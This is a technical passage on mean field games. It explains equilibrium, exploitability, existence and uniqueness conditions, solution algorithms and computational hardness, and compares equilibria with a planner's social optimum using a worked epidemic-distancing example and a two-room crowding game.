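The return J(π; μ) takes the policy and the flow as separate inputs. In a game they depend on each other, because agents choose their policies in response to the flow and those policies produce the flow. A solution must satisfy both relations at once.

### Optimality and consistency

A mean field equilibrium is a policy π and a flow μ with two properties:

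- **Optimality:** π is a best response to μ, so J(π; μ) ≥ J(π'; μ) for every policy π'.
- **Consistency:** μ is the flow that the forward equation gives when everyone uses π, so μ = μ^π.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. In the epidemic game with γ = 1, a population that always goes out produces the infected shares 0.6, 0.6144 and 0.6220. This policy and flow are consistent but not optimal, because an agent facing the flow does better by distancing at time 0. If the share instead stays at 0.6, the best response is to distance at time 0 and then go out. This policy and the constant flow are optimal but not consistent, because the share drops to 0.42 if all susceptible agents distance at time 0.

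Both conditions hold when we pair the same policy with the flow it produces, 0.6, 0.42 and 0.4913. Against this flow, a susceptible agent loses 0.161 by going out at time 0 and does best to go out afterwards. The policy and this flow are therefore an equilibrium of the game at γ = 1.

The forward equation starts at time 0 and needs the policy, while backward induction starts at time T and needs the flow, so one pass in either direction cannot solve the game in general.

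Authors differ slightly on what optimality requires. Guo and Laurière compare returns from the starting distribution, so their definition does not constrain the policy in states that no agent reaches. Cui and Koeppl require the policy to be optimal in every state at every time. The flow is the same under both definitions.

### Equilibrium as a fixed point

Let BR(μ) be the set of best responses to the flow μ. It is a set because ties can occur. Starting from a policy π, one can compute its flow μ^π and then the best responses to that flow, which gives the map

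Γ(π) = BR(μ^π).

A policy π is an equilibrium policy exactly when it is a best response to the flow it produces. This means that π ∈ Γ(π), so π is a fixed point of Γ.

This suggests an algorithm that starts with a guessed flow, computes a best response, computes the flow that this policy produces, and repeats. If the flow stops changing, the last policy and flow form an equilibrium. In the epidemic game with γ = 1, guessing a constant 0.6 leads to distancing at time 0. The resulting flow leads to the same policy, so the algorithm stops after two rounds.

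### Exploitability

A policy that is not an equilibrium policy can still be close to one. The usual measure is its exploitability, the largest gain from deviating alone:

Expl(π) = max over π' of J(π'; μ^π) − J(π; μ^π).

Computing the exploitability of a policy π takes one forward pass to find the population flow, one backward pass to find the best return against that flow, and a subtraction of π's own return. Exploitability is never negative, because a deviating agent could always keep to π, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. If it is at most ε, π is an ε-equilibrium.

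Suppose again that everyone always goes out and γ = 1. At time 1, an infected agent expects to lose 1.7 in total and a susceptible one 0.4977. Going out at time 0 carries a risk of 0.486 and so an expected loss of

0.486 × (1.7 − 0.4977) = 0.584.

Distancing lowers the reward by 0.5, so a susceptible agent gains 0.084 by distancing. An agent who starts infected gains nothing by deviating. Since 40% of agents start susceptible, the exploitability is 0.4 × 0.084 = 0.034. The deviator's return rises from −1.836 to −1.803.

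### How the discount factor changes the equilibria

In the three-step game, most decisions don't depend on what the others do. Infected agents always go out, and everyone goes out at time 2. At time 1 the infected share is at most 0.6144, so the risk is at most 0.498. This is less than the 0.5 penalty for keeping distance, so going out is better. Only the susceptible agents' choice at time 0 is left to determine.

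The table shows the expected loss from going out at time 0, which a susceptible agent compares with the 0.5 that distancing costs:

| γ | Loss if the others distance | Loss if the others go out | Equilibrium choice at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.426 | 0.388 | all go out |
| 0.85 | 0.539 | 0.484 | all distance, or all go out, or about 29% distance |
| 1 | 0.661 | 0.584 | all distance |

Whatever the others do, going out is better at γ = 0.7 and distancing is better at γ = 1. At γ = 0.85 each agent does best by doing what the others do. Going out has an expected loss of 0.539 if the others distance, so the agent distances too. The loss falls to 0.484 if they go out, so the agent also goes out.

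The reason is the risk after time 0. The agent's risk at time 0 is 48.6% in either case, because 60% of the population is infected then. If the others distance, only 42% are infected at time 1, and an agent who is still healthy then has a 34% risk of being ill at time 2, compared with 70% for an agent who is already infected. Staying healthy at first therefore makes a large difference. If the others go out, the healthy agent's later risk rises to almost 50%, so protection at time 0 is worth less because the agent is more likely to catch the disease a step later anyway.

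In the third equilibrium, susceptible agents are indifferent between going out and distancing. This happens when 55.87% of the population is infected at time 1, which requires 71.3% of susceptible agents to go out at time 0 and the rest to distance.

This equilibrium is unstable. If 40% of agents distanced instead, the loss from going out would be 0.506 and more agents would want to distance. If only 20% distanced, the loss would be 0.495 and more would want to go out. Any small shift grows until everyone makes the same choice.

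All three equilibria exist for discount factors between about 0.80 and 0.87. At γ = 0.85 the return is −1.512 if everyone distances, −1.559 in the mixed case and −1.572 if everyone goes out. Everyone would prefer the equilibrium in which all distance, but a population in which all go out cannot reach it through individual changes of policy.

This case also shows that exploitability can be small far from any equilibrium. If half of the susceptible agents distance at time 0 and γ = 0.85, the exploitability is only 0.0024, although the nearest equilibrium is 21 percentage points away. It stays below 0.003 for every other share, because agents are always close to indifferent and so have little reason to deviate.

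### Two rooms

At γ = 0.7 and γ = 1, the epidemic game has an equilibrium without randomisation, but some games have no such equilibrium. In one that Cui and Koeppl use, all agents start in the same place and choose between a left and a right room. Each then receives a reward equal to minus the share of the population in its room.

If everyone uses the same deterministic policy, they all end up in one room and receive −1. A single agent that moved to the empty room would receive 0, so the exploitability is 1. If 60% of the population chooses left, agents in the left room receive −0.6 and those in the right room −0.4, so an agent on the left gains by switching. The population must be split evenly between the rooms for nobody to gain by switching. This happens if every agent chooses left with probability one half, or if half of them always go left and the others always go right.

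Repeated best response never reaches the equilibrium. If an agent expects 60% of the others to be in the left room, its best response is to choose the right room. All agents reason this way, so the left room is empty, and in the next round everyone chooses it. From then on, the whole population switches rooms every round.

One remedy is to move only part of the way at each round. Damping with a weight of 0.1 means that the new flow is 90% of the old average and 10% of the latest response. Another is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 for games with few players. At every round, agents respond to the average of all the flows so far, including the starting guess. The table shows the share in the left room, starting from 60%:

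| Round | Best response only | Damping with weight 0.1 | Fictitious play (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 53.7% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 48.4% | 52% |
| 99 | 0% | 52.6% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 47.4% | 50.1% |

With a fixed weight, the share keeps jumping between 47.4% and 52.6%. In fictitious play, the response in round k has weight 1/(k + 1), so the jumps shrink and the average settles at one half. The best responses themselves still alternate between 0% and 100%. Stopping the algorithm and using the latest response would give the worst possible policy, so the average is the output to use.

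Averaging works here because both rooms' rewards come from a single function. If p is the share on the left, −p and −(1 − p) are the derivatives of

−p²/2 − (1 − p)²/2

with respect to the two shares. This function is largest at p = 0.5. A best response points towards the room where it rises fastest, and fictitious play takes ever smaller steps in that direction, as the Frank–Wolfe method does in optimisation. Guo and Laurière call games with such a function potential mean field games.

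Averaging doesn't eliminate multiple equilibria. In the epidemic game with γ = 0.85, agents distance if they expect fewer than 71.3% of susceptible agents to go out at time 0, and go out if they expect more. Damping or averaging therefore leads to one of the two extreme equilibria, depending on the first guess, and reaches the mixed one only if it starts there.

### When an equilibrium exists

Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon has at least one equilibrium if the transition probabilities and rewards vary continuously with the population distribution. The epidemic game meets this condition because the reward doesn't depend on the infected share and the infection risk is proportional to it.

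The proof uses Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps. Such a map has a fixed point if its domain is closed, bounded and convex, its values are non-empty convex sets, and its graph is closed. Time-indexed policies form such a domain, which is convex because any two policies can be mixed. The set of best responses is non-empty because some action is always optimal, and convex because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. The graph is closed because action values change continuously with the flow, so an action that is optimal along a convergent sequence of flows is still optimal in the limit.

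In the two-room game, the graph of this map has the expected share on the left along the horizontal axis and the best response along the vertical axis. The best response is 1 when the expected share is below one half and 0 when it is above. At one half, agents are indifferent and every value from 0 to 1 is a best response, so the graph has a vertical segment there. This segment crosses the diagonal, where the expected share equals the actual one, at one half. If agents could only use deterministic policies, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, and there would be no fixed point.

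In the epidemic game with γ = 0.85, the jump goes upward, from nobody going out to everybody going out. The graph then meets the diagonal three times, at 0%, 71.3% and 100%.

If rewards are discontinuous, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose the right room always gives a reward of 0, and the left room gives 1 when less than half of the population is in it and −1 otherwise. Every agent then prefers the left room when less than half of the population is there and the right room otherwise, so no split of the population is an equilibrium, even if agents randomise.

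Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and it allows more than one.

### Uniqueness by contraction

A map is a contraction if it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. If each application halves the distance, for example, repeating it brings any two starting guesses toward the same point, so there can be only one fixed point. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated application converges.

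To use it, Guo and Laurière assume that every flow has exactly one best response. Let L_BR be the most that the best response can change per unit of change in the flow, and let L_EMF be a bound on how much the flow can change per unit of change in the policy. If L_BR × L_EMF < 1, there is exactly one equilibrium and repeated best response finds it. Their formula for the second bound is

L_EMF = Σ_{k=0}^{T} (L_P + |S| |A|)^k,

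where L_P measures how strongly the transition probabilities depend on the population, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

This requirement is very strict. In the epidemic game L_P is 1.62, since the infected share is the sum of two entries of ν_t. With three steps L_EMF is about 38, so to meet the requirement the best response could change by at most 0.026 per unit change in the flow. With T = 50, L_EMF is more than 10^37. These are worst-case bounds, and the true sensitivity of the flow is much lower, but the other factor is a problem even in a short game.

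Cui and Koeppl show why by considering an algorithm that always picks a deterministic best response. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the policy cannot change gradually with the flow that agents expect. As the expected flow varies, the resulting flow therefore either stays the same or jumps somewhere, and a map with a jump is not a contraction. So the theorem covers deterministic best responses only in games where the others' behaviour doesn't affect the outcome.

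One way out is to let agents respond less sharply. With a softmax policy, an agent chooses better actions more often but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is its value and the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. In the two-room game, if agents expect a share p on the left, they choose left with probability

1 / (1 + exp((2p − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 1, a guess of 60% leads to 45.0%, then 52.5%, then 48.8%, and the distance to 50% roughly halves each time. With τ = 0.1, the response is still so sharp that the population ends up swinging between almost 0% and almost 100%. The map is a contraction when τ exceeds 0.5.

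Softmax policies give the right equilibrium here because the two rooms are symmetric, but in general they introduce an error. In the last step of the epidemic game, distancing has no benefit and lowers the reward by 0.5. An agent with τ = 0.1 still distances with probability 0.7%, and one with τ = 1 with probability 38%.

Cui and Koeppl prove that the iteration converges at sufficiently high temperatures and that its solution approaches an equilibrium as the temperature goes to zero, but no single temperature is guaranteed to give both convergence and a solution close to equilibrium. They reduce this problem by repeating the calculation with the previous solution as the reference policy, so that raising the temperature moves agents towards that policy instead of towards uniform choice.

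*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature that has the same difficulty. The known conditions require strong regularisation, and in finite-horizon games the required strength grows with the horizon. In games with continuous actions, no artificial randomness is necessary if each agent's objective is sufficiently curved in its action, because the best action is then unique and changes smoothly with the population.

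### Uniqueness by monotonicity

Lasry and Lions found a different condition for uniqueness, which makes no assumption about how sharply agents respond. It has two parts. The transition kernel must not depend on the population, and for any two different joint distributions ν and ν',

Σ_s Σ_a [r_t(s, a, ν) − r_t(s, a, ν')] × [ν(s, a) − ν'(s, a)] < 0.

The condition requires rewards to fall, on average, where the population increases. In the two-room game, with shares p and p' in the left room, the sum is −2(p − p')², so the condition holds.

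The proof is short. Suppose that there are two equilibria with different flows ν and ν'. Write R(ν'; ν) for the return of an agent whose own states and actions follow ν' while the population follows ν. Because each policy is a best response in its own equilibrium,

R(ν; ν) ≥ R(ν'; ν) and R(ν'; ν') ≥ R(ν; ν').

Moving all terms to the left and adding gives the sum above, totaled over time, and shows that this total is at least zero. The condition makes the total negative, which is a contradiction, so there is only one equilibrium flow. The policy may still not be unique if agents are indifferent between actions.

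The argument works only if transitions don't depend on the population, because an agent who adopts the other equilibrium's policy must have the law ν' even while the population follows ν. This fails in the epidemic game, where an agent who distances at time 0 while the others go out has a higher risk at time 1 than it would if everyone distanced.

If the reward depends only on the distribution of states, the sum is zero for two joint distributions with the same state distribution but different actions. The strict condition then fails, but the same proof shows that the flow of states is unique as long as the sum is negative whenever the state distributions differ, as it is for crowd aversion in the concert room.

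Monotonicity excludes games in which agents prefer to be near one another. In one such game, from Magnino and colleagues, the term −(x − m)² makes the sum equal to +2(m − m')² for two populations with average positions m and m'. A game that violates monotonicity can have several equilibria, but doesn't have to.

In an example from Guo and Laurière, the members of a herd choose among several locations, and each is safest with the rest of the herd. If several locations are equally safe, there is an equilibrium at each of them. Their experiment had five locations, three of them equally good, and a horizon of ten steps. They ran an optimisation algorithm 20 times per setting from random starting points near one of the three equilibria. From the closest starting points, 65% to 75% of the runs ended nearest to that equilibrium, compared with 25% to 45% from the most distant ones. The starting point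 thus influences which equilibrium the algorithm finds, and nothing in the model makes one equilibrium preferable to another.

### Computing equilibria in larger games

Under monotonicity, fictitious play and online mirror descent both tend to reduce exploitability. Online mirror descent does so without computing best responses. It evaluates the current policy, adds the resulting action values to a running total, and applies softmax to that total, so one bad round has little effect on the policy once the total is large.

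Guo and Laurière compared several methods in the concert room with a horizon of 20 steps. Repeated best response kept oscillating with high exploitability. With weak crowd aversion, online mirror descent had an exploitability of 0.0077 after 1,000 updates without random pushes, and 0.00075 with them. When crowd aversion was ten times stronger, the same step size left online mirror descent highly exploitable, and a step size a tenth as large worked much better. With this stronger aversion and random pushes, fictitious play was the best method, with an exploitability of 0.17.

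Another method tested on the epidemic game, whose transitions depend on the population, treats equilibrium as an optimisation problem. It minimises the sum of three penalties, which are for violating the forward equation, violating the Bellman equation and using suboptimal actions. The sum is zero exactly at equilibrium. With T = 50, only this method, run with the Adam optimiser, brought exploitability below 1% of its starting value in the time allowed. Fictitious play and online mirror descent did not.

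### Why there is no fast general method

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a finite-horizon mean field game is PPAD-complete, even with only two time steps and transitions that don't depend on the population. This means there is probably no algorithm that solves all mean field games quickly.

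PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may be hard. Its defining problem concerns an enormous network in which every point has at most one way in and one way out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the game.

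One of the proofs turns any two-player game into a mean field game. For the prisoner's dilemma, half of the population starts in a state called Ted and the other half in a state called Jack. At time 0 every agent chooses to confess or stay silent and moves to a state that records this choice. At time 1 each Ted receives his average payoff against the Jacks, and each Jack receives his average payoff against the Teds. A Ted who confessed gets −3 times the fraction of Jacks who confessed. A Ted who stayed silent gets −5 times that fraction, minus the fraction of Jacks who stayed silent.

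In equilibrium, the Teds' and the Jacks' choices are best responses to each other, so the two groups play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Here everybody confesses. For two players with hundreds of options each, the same construction gives a mean field game with a few hundred states. A fast method for solving such mean field games would also solve all two-player games.

The rewards in this construction are linear in the population distribution, and the transitions don't depend on it, so Guo and Laurière's finite list of linear programs applies. The list has one program for each choice of which actions may be used at each time and state, so its length can double with every additional combination of time, state and action. With two states, two actions and T = 50, there are up to 2^204, or about 10^61, programs.

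The result for linear rewards is weaker in one respect. Yardim and colleagues treat the required accuracy as part of the input, so their proof doesn't rule out a method that is slow only at very high accuracy. For more general rewards, built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, they prove hardness at an accuracy that is fixed relative to the number of states.

These results describe the worst case as games get larger, but the three-step epidemic game can be solved in a few lines of arithmetic. For finite-horizon games with monotone rewards and transitions that do not depend on the population, studies listed by Yardim and colleagues show that exploitability falls in proportion to one over the running time under fictitious play and online mirror descent, at least in idealised continuous-time versions of these algorithms.

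### Learning time-dependent equilibria in continuous spaces

With continuous positions and actions, an algorithm can no longer store a policy or a flow as a table. Magnino and colleagues adapt fictitious play to this setting with three neural networks. Each round has three steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy network to find a best response to a population that follows the current average policy.
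2. The program records times, states and actions from this best response and adds them to the records from earlier rounds. It then trains a second network to imitate all of them, which gives the new average policy.
3. It simulates agents who follow the average policy and trains a normalizing flow on their positions.

The second step is needed because fictitious play converges in the average, as in the two-room game, and because averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their behaviour. The networks take the time step as an input, so both the policy and the population distribution can change over time.

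The experiments used the beach bar game with a horizon of 10 steps, and the company-seeking game and the four connected rooms with horizons of 20 steps, with four independent runs each. The method was compared with two simpler versions. One keeps all past best responses and draws from them at random, and the other learns the average policy but estimates the density by replacing agents with bell curves.

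All three versions reduced exploitability to similar levels. In the company-seeking game, exploitability came close to zero within a few rounds, although the game is not monotone and its transitions depend on the population's average position. The full method's advantage is its model of the population. The method produced a smoother crowd around the bar in the beach bar game, and it sampled ten times as fast in a test with 5,000 trajectories in the four rooms.

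The exploitability values are estimates, because computing exploitability requires the best possible deviation, and here a learning algorithm has to find it. If the algorithm misses it, the estimate tends to be too low and the policy looks closer to equilibrium than it is.

Magnino and colleagues also prove a bound on the exploitability after k rounds in terms of the three networks' errors. The bound weights the best-response error in round i by about i/k. If every best response falls short by 0.01, these errors alone add about 0.5 to the bound after 100 rounds. The bound therefore guarantees convergence only if the best-response errors shrink faster than 1/i, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure. The convergence analysis also assumes a unique equilibrium, which they get from monotonicity, so the theory doesn't cover the company-seeking game, and the good result there is experimental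 evidence only.

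## How the model differs from a one-agent decision process

Most of the algorithms in the previous section solve or evaluate a Markov decision process (MDP) in every round. This suggests that a mean field game is only an MDP whose transition kernel and reward take one more argument, μ_t, and that the usual MDP methods can solve it.

We can test this view on the epidemic game by starting with 40% of the population infected instead of 60%. The other rules stay the same, with three steps and γ = 1.

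### With the flow fixed, the agent faces an MDP

If everyone goes out at every step, the infected shares are 0.4, 0.4744 and 0.5340, and multiplying them by 0.81 gives infection risks of 0.324, 0.3843 and 0.4326. An agent needs to know nothing else about the population. With these risks inserted into the kernel, the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities change over time.

When the population's distribution at each time step is fixed in advance, a single agent faces an ordinary finite-horizon MDP. One pass of backward induction therefore finds a best response, at least one best response is deterministic, and the agent gains nothing by observing the distribution.

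If the population flow came from outside the game, the model would be a one-agent decision process with an extra input, and solving that process would be enough. Suppose, for example, that people caught a disease only from wild birds, and that the infected share of the birds followed a known seasonal pattern. That share would then be an input like the date.

### The agents' own policy produces the flow

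In the epidemic game, people catch the disease from one another, so the flow depends on the policy that backward induction is supposed to find.

Policy iteration, a standard method for MDPs, evaluates the current policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. In an MDP, a switch can never lower the return. Guo and Laurière point out that the argument for this does not carry over to mean field games, because updating the population changes the MDP itself.

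Let all susceptible agents start with the policy of distancing at time 0 and going out afterwards. The infected shares are 0.4, 0.28 and 0.3593, and the return is

−0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.28 − 0.3593 = −1.3393.

Against this flow, a susceptible agent at time 0 expects a return of −0.7268 if it distances and −0.7041 if it goes out, so policy iteration switches to going out. If only one agent switches, its return rises from −1.3393 to −1.3257. But all agents make the same switch, so the infected shares rise to 0.4744 and 0.5340, and everyone's return falls to −1.4084.

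The method then stops, because going out at every step is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium. At time 1 the risk is at most 0.3843, so distancing is not worth its penalty of 0.5. At time 0, the expected loss from going out is 0.477 if the others distance and 0.426 if they go out, both below 0.5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has a choice that is better whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody made it.

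### Putting the distribution into the state

The agent's own state does not determine the infected share, so an obvious repair is to add the population distribution to the state.

Suppose that a planner chooses the policy for the whole population. The state is then the distribution μ_t, and the action is a rule π_t that says what the agents in each state do. The forward equation gives the next distribution, which we write Φ_t(μ_t, π_t). The reward is the population's average reward. The Bellman equation becomes

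V_t(μ) = max over π_t of [ Σ_s Σ_a μ(s) π_t(a | s) r(s, a, μ) + γ V_{t+1}(Φ_t(μ, π_t)) ].

This is an MDP, and backward induction solves it. *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the equation to an infinite population and builds a learning algorithm on it. For a finite population with a common objective, *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (2021) proves that an MDP over empirical distributions is equivalent to the original MDP over the states of all N agents. In the MDP over empirical distributions, the planner's action is a joint distribution of states and actions, which combines the instructions for all states. Its state marginal must equal the current distribution of states.

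In the epidemic game, the planner's state is the infected share i. At time 2 everyone should go out, so V_2(i) = −i. At time 1, going out is best for the population as long as i is below about 0.62, which gives

V_1(i) = −i − 0.7i − 0.81 i (1 − i) = −2.51 i + 0.81 i².

At time 0, the planner compares two plans for the susceptible agents:

- Distancing brings −0.4 − 0.3 + V_1(0.28) = −1.3393.
- Going out brings −0.4 + V_1(0.4744) = −1.4084.

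If some agents distance and the others go out, the average return lies between these two numbers. The planner therefore chooses distancing, which is not an equilibrium. Backward induction has solved a different problem, mean field control. Its solution, the social optimum, is the policy that maximises J(π; μ^π), the return when everybody uses π.

The planner and the agent disagree because the agent's infection also harms others. Starting from the plan in which everyone distances, a susceptible agent who goes out falls ill with probability 0.324. The illness costs the agent 1.7 − 0.2268 = 1.4732 on average. At time 1, 72% of the population is healthy and goes out, so each additional infected agent also causes 0.81 × 0.72 = 0.5832 further infections. The agent counts only its own loss:

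0.324 × 1.4732 = 0.477.

The planner counts both:

0.324 × (1.4732 + 0.5832) = 0.666.

Distancing costs 0.5, which lies between the two.

One can also treat the pair (s_t, μ_t) as the state of a single agent that chooses only its own action. An MDP needs a transition rule for its state, but the forward equation gives the rule for μ_t only once the other agents' policy is known. That policy is part of what we are solving for, so the equilibrium condition is still needed.

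### The price of anarchy

*Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) measures the inefficiency of equilibria with a ratio that originated in the study of routing games. It divides the average cost in the worst equilibrium by the average cost under the planner's policy. For the epidemic game this gives

1.4084 / 1.3393 = 1.052,

so selfish behaviour costs about 5% more than necessary.

The ratio of the two returns depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If each healthy step earned 1 and each infected step earned 0, the agents would behave the same way, but the returns would be 1.592 and 1.661, making the planner's only 4.3% higher. The difference between the returns, 0.069, does not depend on the zero point.

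A related measure, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The two measures can differ when there are several equilibria. In the game that starts with 60% infected and has γ = 0.85, the best equilibrium is also the social optimum, so the price of stability is 1. In the worst equilibrium everyone goes out, and the price of anarchy is 1.04.

With 60% infected and γ = 1, both prices are 1. Infection is then so likely that agents distance for their own sake, which is also what the planner wants, so this version of the game cannot show the difference between the two problems.

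### Why agents leave the planner's plan

*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) defines the price of instability as how much one agent can gain by leaving the social optimum while everyone else follows it. In the epidemic game it is 0.6 × 0.0227 = 0.0136, because only the 60% of agents who start healthy can gain. This equals the exploitability of the planner's policy.

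The social optimum can be unsafe even when the price of instability is small. Each agent can gain only 0.0136 by deviating alone, but if all deviate, each loses 0.069. Carmona and colleagues note that, in principle, the price of instability can be arbitrarily close to zero while the price of anarchy is arbitrarily large.

A proof for a continuous-time model, where agents steer their own movement, shows that the gap between the equilibrium and the planner's optimum is zero only in special cases. Roughly, moving one agent slightly must leave the average cost of all the others unchanged. The epidemic game with 60% infected is an exception because its agents have only two actions. They harm others by going out, but taking that harm into account does not change which action is best. When agents can adjust their actions by small amounts, even a slight harm to others usually makes the planner's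 choice differ from the agent's.

They also study what happens when a fraction p of the population pursues its own interest and the rest keeps following the plan. The table shows the expected return of an agent who is healthy at time 0:

| Fraction that leaves the plan | Healthy agent who goes out | Healthy agent who follows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | −0.704 | −0.727 |
| 20% | −0.725 | −0.758 |
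| 50% | −0.757 | −0.806 |
| close to 100% | −0.811 | −0.884 |

Going out is better in every row, and its advantage grows as more agents leave the plan. Agents who still distance lose 0.5 in reward for protection that is worth less and less, since they are likely to catch the disease one step later. Once more than about 21% have left, the free riders get less than the −0.727 they would get if everybody followed the plan. When all agents have left, the population is at the ordinary equilibrium.

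Changing the agents' rewards can make the planner's policy an equilibrium. In the epidemic game, a fine of 0.08 for healthy people who go out at time 0 makes distancing the best choice whatever the others do, so nobody pays it in equilibrium. A fine of 0.03 makes distancing an equilibrium, but going out remains one too, because the incentive to distance is smaller when the others go out.

### Between selfish agents and one planner

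Many situations lie between these extremes. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2025) studies a finite number of very large teams, each directed by a planner who plays against the other planners. The paper treats each team's distribution as part of the state of the planners' game and proves that, under conditions on the model, a Nash equilibrium exists.

Suppose that the population of the epidemic game consists of m equally large cities whose inhabitants mix freely, and that each city decides for its own inhabitants. Starting from a situation in which all cities tell healthy people to distance, one city that sends its people out changes its average cost by

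−0.0136 + 0.0828 / m.

The first number is the gain of a single deviating agent. The second reflects the harm that the city's inhabitants do to one another, which grows with the city's share of the population. The sum is positive with up to six cities, so no city gains by leaving the plan, but with seven or more, each city gains by sending its people out.

The opposite situation, in which every city lets its people go out, is an equilibrium if there are at least three cities. With one or two cities, only distancing is stable. Three to six cities can end up in either equilibrium.

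Carmona and colleagues also propose an intermediate model, but without teams. Each agent minimises a weighted average of its own cost, with weight 1 − λ, and the cost that would result if everyone did the same, with weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the mean field game, and λ = 1 gives mean field control. In the epidemic game, λ = 1/m gives the same calculation as m cities, so distancing becomes an equilibrium once λ reaches about 0.16. For their own model, they prove that if the costs satisfy the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, the average cost in equilibrium never rises as λ increases.

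### The linear programme and its mean field version

Linear programming shows the same difference in another form. A best response to a fixed flow solves a linear programme whose unknowns are the probabilities d_t(s, a) in the occupation measure. It maximises

Σ_t Σ_s Σ_a d_t(s, a) r_t(s, a, μ_t),

where r_t includes the discount factor. The constraints are that d starts from μ_0 and obeys the agent's transition probabilities, which gives six equations in the three-step epidemic game.

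In the game, the population's joint distribution ν must equal d, but d must be optimal for the agent with the population flow held fixed. Setting ν = d before maximising gives the planner's problem again, because changing ν would then change everyone's rewards and transition probabilities.

Guo and Laurière do this with the dual linear programme. Its unknowns are numbers v_t(s), one for each time and state, which must be at least as large as any return the agent can obtain from there. For each action, the slack

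z_t(s, a) = v_t(s) − r_t(s, a, ν_t) − Σ_s' P_t(s' | s, a, ν_t) v_{t+1}(s')

measures how far the action falls short of v_t(s). (At time T the last term is absent.) The constraints of the dual require every slack to be zero or positive. Linear programming theory then gives a test for optimality that involves no maximisation: d is optimal exactly when some admissible v gives zero slack to every action that the agent takes with positive probability. Only after writing the test in this form do they set d equal to ν.

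An equilibrium is therefore a solution of a system of equations and inequalities. Guo and Laurière turn this system into a minimisation problem called mean-field occupation measure optimisation (MF-OMO), the method with three penalties from the previous section. The penalty for suboptimal actions is the sum of ν_t(s, a) z_t(s, a) over all t, s and a.

The planner's policy at 40% infected illustrates this penalty. If v is the optimal value function against the flow this policy produces, the other two penalties are zero. Distancing at time 0 is the only action with both positive probability and positive slack, and its slack is 0.0227. A share of 0.6 of the population takes this action, so the total is 0.0136, which again equals the exploitability. If everyone goes out, the total is zero.

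For the three-step game, MF-OMO has 30 unknowns: twelve in ν, twelve in z and six values. Because the kernel depends on the population, a search over even this few unknowns can stop at a local optimum, leaving the total positive.

### Learning while the others learn

The difference also matters for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from observed rewards and transitions without knowing the rules. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts these estimates slightly towards what the agent observes. The usual proof that the estimates converge assumes the rules stay fixed.

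In a mean field game, the rules for an individual agent change whenever the other agents change their policy. Suppose an agent learns the value of going out when it is healthy at time 1. The value is −0.2268 if the others distance at time 0, but −0.3843 once they have learned to go out at time 0. The agent's earlier experience is then misleading, even though the state and action are the same. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) gives this feedback between individual decisions and collective behaviour as the reason a single-agent description is inadequate.

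One way to give a learning agent a fixed MDP is to train in rounds, freezing the population while the agent learns and updating it after each round. This requires a simulator that can hold the population fixed.

Angiuli and colleagues update the action values and the population distribution at the same time, but at different speeds. Their agent cannot observe the population, so it estimates the distribution and updates the estimate from its own state. If the estimate changes much more slowly than the action values, the agent has time to learn a best response to an almost constant population, and the algorithm approaches the mean field equilibrium. If the estimate changes much faster, it follows every change in the agent's policy, and the same algorithm approaches the social optimum. They tested the algorithm on a problem for which they could calculate both solutions exactly. It is designed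 for an infinite horizon and policies that do not depend on time, so it would need changes before it could solve the three-step epidemic game.

Average reward does not measure whether a program has solved a mean field game. With 40% of agents infected at the start, the planner's policy earns −1.339 and the equilibrium policy earns −1.408. The planner's policy earns more but does not solve the game, so testing a program requires a measure such as exploitability.

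### Three problems side by side

The table compares a one-agent MDP with the two problems that arise for a population of agents. All three have finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon.

The continuity condition that guarantees that an equilibrium exists also guarantees that a social optimum exists. It makes J(π; μ^π) continuous in π, and the set of policies is closed and bounded, so some policy maximizes J(π; μ^π).

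Neither population problem necessarily has a deterministic solution. In the two-room game, where agents dislike crowding, the planner's optimum, like the equilibrium, puts half of the population in each room. The average reward is then −0.5, compared with −1 if a deterministic policy sends everyone to the same room.

| | One-agent MDP | Mean field game | Mean field control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | known for each time, state and action | also depend on the population, which the agent cannot influence | also depend on the population, which the planner moves |
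| Rewards | known for each time, state and action | also depend on the population, which the agent cannot influence | also depend on the population, which the planner moves |
| Policy | own state and time | own state and time | own state and time, the same for everyone |
| What is optimised | J(π) | J(π; μ) with μ fixed, where μ must equal μ^π | J(π; μ^π) |
| Does a solution exist? | always | if rewards and transitions are continuous in the distribution | if rewards and transitions are continuous in the distribution |
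| Is it unique? | the best return is; policies can tie | not in general, and equilibria can have different returns | the best return is; policies can tie |
| Is there a deterministic solution? | always | not always | not always |
| Method | one pass of backward induction, or a linear programme | repeated forward and backward passes, or MF-OMO | backward induction over distributions |

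## How well the model describes a finite number of agents

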